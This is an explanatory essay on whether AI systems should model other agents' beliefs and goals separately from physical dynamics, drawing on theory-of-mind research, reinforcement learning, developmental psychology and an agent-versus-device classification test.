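# Learning a model of other agents' minds separately from a model of the physical world

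## Minds and physical things as two kinds of object to predict

An AI system that works around people, animals or other AI systems has to predict what they will do, as well as how objects will move. It can use one model for both, or it can keep a model of the physical world and a separate model of what other agents perceive, believe and want.

Ann puts a snack in the left cupboard and leaves the room. While she is out, Bob moves the snack to the right cupboard and shuts both doors. A household robot has watched all of this and must predict which cupboard Ann will open when she comes back hungry. If it knows only where things are and that hungry people go to the food, it predicts the right cupboard, but Ann opens the left one. The rule works nearly every time because people mostly know where they put their food. It fails here because Ann acts on where she thinks the snack is, and Bob has moved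 it without her knowing.

The robot is the *modeller*, the AI that is building a model of the world and of others, and Ann is the *target*, the agent whose behaviour it is trying to predict. An *agent* is any system whose behaviour is well described as pursuing goals based on what it perceives. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the snack being on the right, the doors being shut and Ann standing in the doorway. An *action* is something an agent does that can change the state. An *observation* is what an agent senses, which is usually much less than the whole state. When Ann returns, she observes two shut doors, and she would observe the same two doors wherever the snack was.

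A *belief* is what the target takes to be true, which may be false, and a *goal* is an outcome the target wants. The target's beliefs and goals make up its *mental state*, which the modeller cannot see and has to infer. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation or mental state.

### The model in four parts

With these terms, the separated model comes to four rules. The subscript $t$ counts moments, and the vertical bar reads "given".

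$$\text{Physics:}\quad T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t)$$

$$\text{Perception:}\quad O(o_t \mid s_t)$$

$$\text{Mental update:}\quad m_t = U(m_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

$$\text{Choice:}\quad \pi(a_t \mid m_t)$$

The physics rule $T$ gives the probability of the next state from the present state and the actions of all $n$ agents. The *perception function* $O$ gives the probability of each observation the target might receive in a given state. The update rule $U$ combines the target's old mental state with its new observation to give its new mental state, and the choice rule $\pi$ is the target's policy. $T$ is the *physical model*, $U$ and $\pi$ are the core of the *mind model*, and $O$ connects the two. To run the model forward, the modeller applies $O$, $U$ and $\pi$ to each target, uses the resulting actions in $T$ to get a new state, and repeats.

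For Ann the run goes like this:

| Moment | Physical state | What reaches Ann | Ann's belief | Ann's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snack on the left | The snack on its shelf | Snack on the left | Leaves |
| 2 | Bob moves the snack | The hallway | Snack on the left | Stays out |
| 3 | Snack on the right, doors shut | Two shut doors | Snack on the left | Opens the left door |

The prediction is correct because the physical state $s_t$ does not appear in the update rule or the choice rule. The snack's real position can therefore affect Ann only through what she observes, and between moments 1 and 3 she observes nothing that bears on it.

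The omission is easy to lose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of the field, write down rules for perception, physics, memory and choice that are close to these four. But their formula for choice also lists the physical environment among the things an action may depend on, although their explanation of it mentions only memory and observations. Taken literally, the formula would allow the snack's true position to steer Ann's hand. (Their perception rule has a refinement that the one above lacks: what an agent observes depends on where it chooses to look, as well as on the state.)

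Small changes to the story show what each rule does. If the cupboards have glass doors, only $O$ changes. Ann now sees the snack on the right and goes there. If Ann is forgetful, $U$ changes. If she came back for a mug, her beliefs about the snack are the same but her goal is different, so the same $\pi$ gives a different action. If the right-hand shelf slopes and the snack slides out onto the counter, $T$ describes the slide, and no one's mind is involved until Ann notices it.

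### One predictor for everything

The alternative is a *joint model*: a single predictor of everything that happens, with no separate part for agents. In its plainest form it gives

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the modeller itself observes at moment $t$, its own actions included. Nothing in the formula marks Ann off from the cupboard. The generative video models that Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, describe have roughly this form, since their developers train them to produce the most likely next frames, and people and furniture are alike patches of the frame.

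AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is a theoretical extreme that no real computer could run. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Any other agent in AIXI's world is represented somewhere inside those programs, with no label marking it as an agent.

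A joint model can predict Ann correctly. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models of an environment, of an agent and of the two coupled together. It defines the states of a joint model by what they predict, so two histories count as the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. Suppose two histories of the kitchen differ only in whether Ann was in the room when Bob moved the snack. Different things follow from them, so an accurate joint model has to put them in different states, and it therefore carries the information about what Ann saw in some form. But that information need not be in any one place, and the model may have no reason to use the same machinery for Ann's beliefs about snacks as for Bob's beliefs about his keys.

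### Other agents as part of the environment

Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, treats other agents like physical things, mostly by default. It usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The actions are all the learner's, so the transition function has to cover the movement of everything else. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman called this view "solipsistic" because other agents can only be part of the environment, and so their behaviour has to be fixed.

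The folding-in is easy to write down. Let $a$ be the learner's action and $b$ the action of one other agent, who follows the policy $\pi_B(b \mid s)$. The learner can average over what the other might do:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_B(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The result, $T'$, is a valid transition function for a world with a single agent, as long as $\pi_B$ stays the same and depends only on $s$. An agent that is learning breaks the first condition, and the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* list this difficulty as the "moving target problem". Ann breaks the second because her choice depends on what she remembers. Suppose two kitchens both have the snack on the right, the doors shut and Ann in the doorway, but she watched Bob through the window in only one of them. The state $s$ is the same in both, but she opens different doors. To fix $T'$, the designer has to add what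 Ann remembers to the state, which means starting to model her mind.

Littman's remedy was the Markov game, in which the transition function takes one action from each agent, as $T$ does in the four-part model. He tested it on a toy version of soccer with two players on a four-by-five grid. One learner used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state and, in this set-up, no record of what the opponent did. It trained against an opponent that moved at random, then won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-written strategy. Littman then stopped its training and trained a challenger to beat it, and the Q-learner won no games against this challenger. Two learners that used his method, minimax-Q, won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained the same way.

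This is decent evidence that a learner does worse when it treats an opponent as part of the environment, but it offers little support for modelling minds. Littman attributed the zero largely to Q-learning finding policies with no randomness, because every such attack in this game has a perfect defence. Minimax-Q includes the opponent's actions in its calculation and assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the learner, without representing what the opponent believes or wants.

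### Why the split needs a justification

Ann is made of the same kind of matter as the cupboard. Her belief about the snack is presumably some arrangement of her brain, so a complete enough description of the physical state would include it. Physics applied to that description would already predict that her hand goes to the left door, without using $O$, $U$ or $\pi$. Separating the mind model from the physical model is therefore the modeller's choice of description rather than a fact about the world, and the modeller needs a reason for it.

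Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about an agent that reasons about itself. They call AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it through fixed channels. A real agent is inside its environment, is smaller than it, is made of the same kinds of parts, and has no well-defined input and output channels. The same is true of any agent we try to predict. For example, physics does not define the point at which light on Ann's retina stops being part of the kitchen and becomes an observation.

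The best-known account of such a choice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the *physical stance*, the predictor works out a thing's physical make-up and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. In the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The prediction is then that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. (Between the two Dennett puts a design stance, which relies on what a thing's design is for, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the time on its dial.)

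*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) applies all three stances to one chess computer. An opponent does best to use the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer should use the design stance, and someone repairing it should use the physical stance. The stances don't contradict each other. The best stance for predicting Ann also depends on the situation. If she slips on a wet floor on the way to the cupboard, her beliefs about the snack don't help predict where she lands.

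A predictor can choose which stance to take but not how well it works. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates this with a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both listen as Mrs Gardner learns by phone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up a bottle of wine. The person predicts at once that a car will stop in the drive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only through an enormous calculation that includes each intersection where the car has to brake. Dennett concludes that a Martian who saw only particles would miss a pattern that is really there. Philosophers still dispute what this shows about the reality of beliefs, but an engineer needs only the practical half of the argument. A modeller much smaller than its world cannot represent Ann's brain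 in atomic detail, but it can predict her quite well using a few variables for what she saw and what she wants.

Dennett's rule for filling in those variables also closely resembles the perception and update rules. He proposes treating a system as believing all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A false belief then needs a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mainly of true beliefs. Ann's belief fits this rule because it was true when she formed it, and Bob made it false without her noticing.

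### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists used the term *theory of mind* for this ability before AI researchers did. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system yields predictions about behaviour. They also distinguished reasoning about minds from reasoning about physical things, writing that they were "less interested in the ape as a physicist than as a psychologist".

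In Premack and Woodruff's first test, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched short videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought this suggested that she understood what the man wanted, but conceded that the test could not rule out simpler explanations, such as familiarity with similar sequences of events. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about what belongs in a theory of mind. It assigns the fact that walls are solid to intuitive physics, even though any working model of a person in a maze has to include it. The kitchen example raises the same difficulty, because predicting what Ann believes requires knowing that a wooden door blocks sight, which is a fact about doors.

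AI researchers have recently reframed the distinction in terms of *world models*, the internal models a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change. Fung and colleagues, at Meta, separate physical world models, which cover objects, their spatial relations and their motion, from mental world models, which represent the beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions of users or other AI agents. In one of their examples, which is close to Ann's, one person is mistaken about where an object is, another knows better, and the system has to predict what the mistaken person will do. Liu and colleagues instead use a mental model that tracks both physical and psychological attributes, so it contains a physical model rather than being separate from one.

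The term "mental world model" does not yet have a settled meaning. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of video generation, uses it for a model that can reason about what might have been and so think and act more like a person, rather than for a model of someone else's mind. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) argues for joining models of minds with models of the physical world, partly on the ground that work on social prediction often uses abstract settings with too little physical detail to affect what anyone does.

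## Deciding whether to learn one model or two

Whether to build one predictor or two depends a good deal on what the modeller will later need to know. Baltieri and colleagues formalize this for the simplest case, where a single agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. Their environment model predicts what the agent would observe if it took certain actions, their agent model predicts what the agent would do if it received certain observations, and their joint model predicts what the agent and environment will actually do together.

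The environment model outputs observations rather than states, so it is a physical model with the perception function attached. The agent model is a simple mind model that need not represent beliefs or goals.

### When two histories count as the same

A history $h$ consists of all actions and observations before moment $t$. Under the rule for joint states, histories count as the same if they lead to the same predictions. This rule applies to all three models, but each model predicts something different. We write $A_{t:}$ for all actions and $O_{t:}$ for all observations from moment $t$ onwards.

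For the environment, two histories are equivalent if every possible sequence of future actions would bring the same observations, with the same probabilities, after either of them:

$$h \sim_E h' \iff \Pr(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:},\, h) = \Pr(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:},\, h')$$

For the agent, they are equivalent if every possible sequence of future observations would lead it to act in the same way:

$$h \sim_M h' \iff \Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h) = \Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:},\, h')$$

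(The actions start one moment later because the agent's next action responds to the current observation.) For the joint model, the histories only have to give the same forecast of what will happen:

$$h \sim_J h' \iff \Pr(A_{t:}, O_{t:} \mid h) = \Pr(A_{t:}, O_{t:} \mid h')$$

The environment and agent relations cover every possible future input, including inputs that will never occur. The joint relation has no inputs, so it covers only what this agent and this environment do when they run together.

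### A hidden bit

Baltieri and colleagues show how much this matters using an environment with one hidden bit. The agent has two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, which is wrong with a fixed probability $\eta$ below one half. This illustration uses $\eta = 0.1$.

The agent is a controller with three memory states. It resets and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting. If the reading is 0, it resets immediately.

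Consider the environment model first. It has to cover any sequence of actions, including a long run of holds. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 9 here, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, one reading of 1 gives a 90% chance that the bit is 1, two give 98.8% and three give 99.86%. If $p$ is that chance, the probability that the next hold gives another 1 is

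$$\eta + p(1 - 2\eta)$$

which comes to 82%, 89.0% and 89.9% in the three cases. The number creeps towards 90% without reaching it, so each extra reading gives a slightly different prediction and therefore a new state. The environment model has infinitely many.

The agent model has three states, one for each memory state of the controller. The joint model has five, because this controller never holds more than twice in a row:

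| Controller's next action | Readings since the last reset | Chance the bit is 1 | Chance the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Makes no difference | 50% |
| First hold | 1 | 90% | 82% |
| First hold | 0 | 10% | 18% |
| Second hold | 1, then 1 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| Second hold | 0, then 1 | 50% | 50% |

The infinitely many states all come from an environment with a few rules, involving one bit, two actions and an error rate. The number of states measures how many different predictions the model has to distinguish, not how hard the rules are to write down or learn.

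### Questions a joint model cannot answer

Suppose the controller is about to reset, and someone asks what the next reading would be if it held instead. The natural way to get this from a joint model is to divide:

$$\Pr(o \mid a, h) = \frac{\Pr(a, o \mid h)}{\sum_{o'} \Pr(a, o' \mid h)}$$

The controller never holds at this point, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined. The five-state model predicts this system as well as any model can, but it can't be used to answer questions about behaviour that never occurs.

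Baltieri and colleagues fill such gaps with a failure symbol. They prove that the joint model determines the resulting environment model, which has at most one state more than the joint model (six in the example). A joint model therefore contains a model of the environment, but only for actions that the agent takes, in the circumstances where it takes them. It also contains a model of the agent, but only for observations that the environment supplies. In the example, this second restriction loses nothing. The readings are noisy, so any sequence of them can occur, and the model of the agent keeps all three of the controller's states.

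The data from Ann's kitchen is more limited. Suppose Bob moves the snack only when Ann is out. A joint model trained on this household can be perfectly accurate without having any state for "Ann watched him do it", so it has no basis for predicting what she would do if she had watched. A trained neural network would still output a prediction, since it rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but no data would have shaped that prediction. The problem is worse if the robot is deciding what to do. It may be considering telling Ann about the snack, which nobody in the household has ever done, and it needs to predict her response beforehand.

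A separated model can at least attempt an answer. It applies Ann's update rule to her observation of Bob moving the snack, infers that she believes the snack is on the right, and predicts the right-hand door. But it has no more data on Ann than the joint model has. It fills the gap by assuming that Ann updates her beliefs about snacks as she does about other things, such as the keys she once watched Bob move, so its prediction may be wrong if she doesn't.

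### The case for two models

The same assumption lets a modeller reuse what it has learned. Doors block sight for everyone, so one physical model serves for every person in the house. Ann keeps her preferences and her forgetfulness when she visits someone else's kitchen, so the model of her still applies there. If a company's robots work with 50 people in 20 kitchens, there are 1,000 pairings of person and kitchen. A learner that treated every pairing as a new problem would need data on all of them, whereas a separated one needs data on only the 50 people and 20 kitchens. A sensible joint learner would need less data than the first, because a neural network shares much of what it learns between similar cases, but it isn't guaranteed to share the right parts.

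The number of states can multiply in a similar way within one household. Baltieri and colleagues show that if the environment's state and the agent's state are together enough to predict the interaction, the number of joint states is at most the product of the two state counts. When most combinations of kitchen and mind can occur and matter, a joint model may need nearly that many states, while separate models need only the sum. The opposite happens in the hidden-bit example, where the coupling between agent and environment rules out nearly everything the environment model has to cover.

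Chandra and colleagues give another reason, taken from software. Programmers often write in small languages made for one kind of task, such as Stan, a language for statistical analysis. A program in Stan is usually shorter and faster than the same program in a general-purpose language, and certain mistakes in it are impossible, but Stan is unsuited to other tasks, such as writing a video game. Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is a language of this sort, with "knows", "wants" and "thinks" among its basic terms. The terms combine freely, so the same language can describe one person in a maze or three people guessing at each other's plans. A fixed diagram of variables and their links would need redrawing for each case.

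Two separate models are also easier to check than one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models by the laws their predictions must follow, and puts physical laws in a different class from social laws, which involve beliefs, goals and norms. A developer can often test physical predictions against a simulator, but the simulator can't show what Ann believes. With separate models, the developer can test the physics alone and, when a prediction about Ann fails, find out whether the mistake was about the door, what she saw or what she wanted. Some researchers also want a separate mind model for safety reasons, so that they can limit or remove it.

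### The case for one

A separate model of other agents' minds is harder to train than a joint model of minds and the physical world. A joint model is trained to predict what the modeller observes next, so every second of a recording provides training data. Recordings don't include other agents' beliefs, so the modeller has to infer them from behaviour while also learning how beliefs produce behaviour, and several combinations of belief and goal may fit the same actions.

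Errors also arise at the interface between the two models. If the physical model mistakes a glass door for a wooden one, the perception function will indicate that Ann couldn't see the snack, and even a flawless mind model will then give the wrong prediction. If the perception function is right about each event 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about ten events in a row only about 60% of the time. Training a single network end to end can compensate for some of these errors, because training adjusts all the network's parts to improve the final prediction.

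Using two models also risks drawing the boundary between them in the wrong place. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems mix their classes of law, and much of what people do is mixed in this way. Ann might leave the top shelf alone because she doesn't want what is on it, because she can't reach it or because her shoulder hurts. A designer has to decide which model handles the shoulder, a decision that joint learning avoids.

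The most persuasive argument for one model, at least to many engineers, is that large single networks already predict people well. Developers train language models on text of every kind, without reserving any part of the model for minds, and the models complete a story like Ann's with the left-hand door. Tests on a network's internals are needed to tell whether it has formed a separate mind model on its own. Video generation is also moving toward single networks. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* describes a video model as having an internal state that covers physical dynamics, the uses of objects and the intentions of agents, all updated by one function. In practice, it adds, this is "a single, monolithic mapping" from inputs to frames. It forecasts, but does not show, that a mental world model may emerge inside later physical ones.

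The success of large networks weakens the argument from unanswerable questions but doesn't refute it. A network trained on a large share of everything people have written has met countless stories in which someone did or didn't see an object being moved, so few questions about snacks fall outside its data. Far more will fall outside the data of a robot that learns from a few months in one household. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much the modeller's future questions will differ from its training data. A joint model is probably better for forecasting ordinary behaviour in familiar places. The case for two models is strongest when the modeller has little data and has to plan actions nobody around it has taken before.

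### Brain imaging

People face the same prediction problem, and there is fairly good evidence that they handle minds and objects somewhat differently. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned the brains of adults reading short stories. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a review that pools many such studies, reproduces some of the stories. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche. It is really a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. The reader has to say what kind of car she will think it is when she sees it. In a control story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is being developed. The reader has to say what the photograph shows.

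Both stories involve a representation that doesn't match the world, but only Emily's representation is in a mind. A region at the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear, responded to the belief stories but not to the false representations in the control stories. It also responded more to stories about what a character was thinking than to physical descriptions of people, so the mere presence of a person doesn't explain the result.

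The finding has replicated well. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* reports the same contrast between belief and photograph stories in 462 neurotypical adults, with strong responses in both temporo-parietal junctions and in the other regions that earlier work linked to theory of mind. In a later chapter, Saxe recalls that laboratories in different countries, using different tasks and scanners, all got basically the same answer.

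Researchers disagree more about what the region does. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, objected that it also responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve thinking about minds. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, replied that redirecting attention and thinking about minds use neighbouring but distinct regions.

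Understanding a story about a photograph also takes little physical reasoning. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* makes a more relevant comparison, measuring responses to surprising physical events and surprising actions across 42 brain regions. Many regions responded more to one kind of event than the other. Among these specialised regions, those that reacted to surprises of one kind tended not to react to surprises of the other. But some events engaged both sets of regions. An agent moving in a straight line is surprising only if it passes through a solid object, and to be surprised by that, a viewer needs to know something about both agents and solid objects.

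### Williams syndrome

Brain imaging shows which regions are active, but not whether one ability can fail while the other keeps working. *Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology* (Kamps, Julian and colleagues, 2017) investigated this by studying Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that severely impairs spatial abilities and leaves social ones relatively intact. The study tested 16 adults with the syndrome (average age 24) and 16 typically developing children of about nine who had similar raw scores on an intelligence test.

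Everyone watched six-second videos. The physics task had 54 test trials. In each, the camera circled an unstable tower of blocks, and the viewer said whether the tower would fall towards the red or the green side. The psychology task had 28 test trials. In each, a child played with Lego, and the viewer said whether the child was alone or playing with a friend out of shot.

The adults with Williams syndrome did worse on physics than on psychology, and 14 of the 16 showed this pattern. Among the children, 12 of 16 did better on physics. This difference between the groups was large and very unlikely to be chance ($F(1,30) = 33.51$, $p < 0.001$). It arose because the adults scored between 14 and 29 percentage points below the children on the physics task, which used towers, while the two groups scored about equally on the psychology task. A separate group of 16 four-year-olds matched the adults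 on the physics task but did worse than them on the psychology task.

This result is useful because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite pattern. Kamps and colleagues review work in which autistic people had trouble with false-belief tasks but did well on comparable tasks about photographs or machines. If minds are harder to reason about than objects, one general system could produce that pattern by failing only at the harder problem. Williams syndrome rules out that simple explanation because it impairs reasoning about physics but not about minds.

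Caution is still warranted because people with Williams syndrome have trouble with many spatial tasks, and judging whether a tower will fall is partly spatial. Kamps and colleagues reply that these people perceive spatial arrangements about as well as matched controls do, and that predicting a fall involves weight and gravity as well as shape. Studies of the general population give this reply some support. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues, 2023) found that people who did well on one physical prediction task tended to do well on others, and that spatial reasoning didn't account for this. *When it all falls down* likewise found that physical prediction and spatial reasoning are related but separable.

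The psychology task is weaker evidence, because a viewer can often tell from glances and pauses that a child has company without working out what the child believes. So the study shows that physical prediction can fail while some social perception survives, but not that a full model of beliefs and goals survives.

### Doubts about infants

Psychologists used to make another argument for separate systems, that children seemed to track beliefs from a very early age. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. If children that young track false beliefs, the ability might be partly innate, which would suggest that natural selection favoured a dedicated model of minds.

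Attempts to replicate the finding have failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried with 48 children and again with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then tested 160 toddlers with materials and procedures as close as possible to the originals, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half the toddlers looked to the right place even when predicting the action didn't require understanding beliefs. The method may therefore be at fault, in which case these failures are weak evidence about what toddlers understand.

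ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, first tested whether viewers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is easier than understanding false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the results. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character had hidden. The 703 adults expected the chaser to go to the hiding place when it knew, and showed no such expectation when it didn't. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked towards the hiding place in both cases. Lucie Zimmer, one of the researchers, writes in a dissertation that they did so more strongly when the chaser was ignorant, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

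Testing more infants doesn't explain a result like that. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from a decade of ManyBabies projects that larger samples often exposed measurement problems without solving them, since an infant's long look can mean surprise, interest or confusion.

The evidence from spoken tests is much stronger. *Actions do not speak louder than words* summarises decades of work in which children from around the age of four predict that someone like Ann will look where she left the object, while younger children point to where it is now. Children could therefore build a mind model from several years of experience. The evidence for separate systems in adults doesn't depend on infant studies, but the claim that people start life with a working model of beliefs has lost much of its support.

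### Separate but not sealed off

In *How physical information is used to make sense of the psychological world*, the most recent review of this literature, Shari Liu, Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning about minds depends on reasoning about objects in two ways. People treat others' bodies as physical things that act in a physical world, and they use physical knowledge to work out what others want, feel and know. If Ann climbs onto a wobbly chair to reach a jar, an observer concludes that she wants the jar's contents quite badly, but only because the observer knows that wobbly chairs can tip over.

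In an earlier preprint, Liu, Outa and Akbıyık accept that naive physics and naive psychology are different domains with different concepts, but reject the further claim that they are modules closed off from each other's information. They describe them instead as parallel and integrated systems. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted more broadly that thought could be divided up, because almost any piece of knowledge can turn out to bear on any question. The four-part model from Ann's kitchen can accommodate this integration, since the perception function carries physical facts into the mind model and the target's actions carry the results back. But it may need a wider connection. To predict that Ann will avoid the chair, the mind model needs her own estimate of how likely the chair is to tip, so it has to use something like a physical model while working out her choice.

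### From people to machines

The human evidence shows that this kind of division can work. Human brains seem to predict people and objects with partly separate systems that exchange a lot of information. They do it well enough for daily life, using little energy and far less data than a large neural network.

Saxe and Kanwisher's brain scans don't show that people predict well because their brains are divided this way. There is no group of people with undivided brains to compare with, and the separation might have more to do with evolutionary history or how brain tissue is wired than with better prediction. The scans also don't show that a designer has to impose the split. If much of an adult's mind model develops through experience, a single network might also develop specialised parts during training, and a scan of its activity might then look a lot like Saxe and Kanwisher's. Designers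 can't learn from human brain scans whether imposing the split or letting it develop would take fewer resources or be more reliable in a machine.

To help decide between one model and two, engineers could train a joint model and a separated one on the same recordings with the same computing budget, then test both on combinations left out of the training data, such as Ann in a kitchen where only Bob had cooked, or Ann watching a kind of move she had never watched before. If the separated model did no better on these tests, most of the extra work of building it would be hard to justify.

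## Telling agents from everything else

A modeller must first decide which things to apply its mind model to. The kitchen contains Ann, Bob, a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner and a trail of ants, and the robot's camera images don't label which of them have beliefs and goals.

To tell agents from everything else, the modeller has to draw a boundary around a system, deciding which pieces of the data belong to it and what passes into and out of it. The modeller also has to classify the system as an agent or as a *device*, a system better described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. In practice the boundary comes first, but most tests for agents start from a given boundary, and these tests show what a good boundary has to provide.

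### Comparing two predictors

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into a calculation. For a system that receives an input $x_t$ and returns an output $y_t$ at each moment, it compares how well two predictors explain the outputs.

The device predictor is a mixture, or weighted average, of input-output rules. Each rule $d$ gives the observed outputs some probability and has a prior weight $w_d$:

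$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

The agent predictor is a mixture of goal-seekers. For each goal $u$, the modeller works out the policy $\pi_u$ of a system that pursues $u$, allowing for some mistakes:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

The modeller starts with even odds between the two, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

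Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are $4^{24}$ rules, or nearly 300 trillion. Averaging over these rules, while allowing for random departures from them, only requires counting. If a context has come up $n$ times before and the triangle moved left in $k$ of them, the probability that it moves left this time is $(k+1)/(n+4)$.

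An agent in this world wants one of the balloons. The modeller computes the best moves towards that balloon from every cell, and assumes the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ is unknown, it averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. If the triangle wants that balloon, the average probability of these moves is 1/11. Each balloon has a quarter of the prior weight, so the agent predictor gives this run a probability of at least 1/44. Guessing each move at random would give it about one in a million.

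The results are easier to compare as log losses. A predictor that gave the observed behaviour a probability of $p$ has a log loss of $-\ln p$ nats. Lower is better, and each nat of difference between two predictors multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight run to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
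| Slow route to a balloon (66 steps, where 36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The straight run favours the agent by $18.16 - 11.31 = 6.85$ nats, a likelihood ratio of $e^{6.85}$, or about 940. Circling is classified as a device because the same few contexts keep recurring with the same response. A loop that met four contexts six times each would have a log loss of 17.7 nats under the device model, close to the actual 18.01. The mixture of goals predicted the circles worse than random guessing, which would have a log loss of 34.7 nats over 25 moves.

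Guessing also does better than both predictors on the random walk, at 138.6 nats. The test still returns "device" with a probability of 92%, because it compares only two explanations and cannot reject both.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. The device predictor's log loss is 64.5 nats. If each agent must keep a single goal throughout, the agent predictor's loss is 92.1 nats, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent predictor's loss falls to 30.3 nats, and the odds for the same movements become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. An agent can therefore be classified as a device just because the modeller's idea of an agent was too narrow. People often change goals partway,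 as when someone sets off for a snack and stops to answer the phone.

The test also doesn't reveal what is inside the system. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, includes a neural network that picks a move from a board position without looking ahead. Although this network only reacts, a list of its millions of weights is a far longer description than "it wants to win at Go". By contrast, someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

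### What the test takes for granted

These experiments assume that someone has already separated agents from everything else, that the agent knows the layout of its world, and that it wants one of four things. Their results depend heavily on each assumption.

If the modeller considered a million equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the new ones explained the straight run, the log-probability of the run under the agent model would fall by $\ln(250{,}000)$, or 12.4 nats. This exceeds the 6.85-nat margin, so the same run would now look like a device's. A modeller that considers many goals needs either longer observations or a prior that favours some goals over others.

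Assuming that an agent knows its environment leads to errors with Ann, because a modeller that credits her with knowing where the snack really is will count her walk to the left cupboard as a string of mistakes. The general version of the theory lets an agent be uncertain about its environment, but the grid experiments don't use that version.

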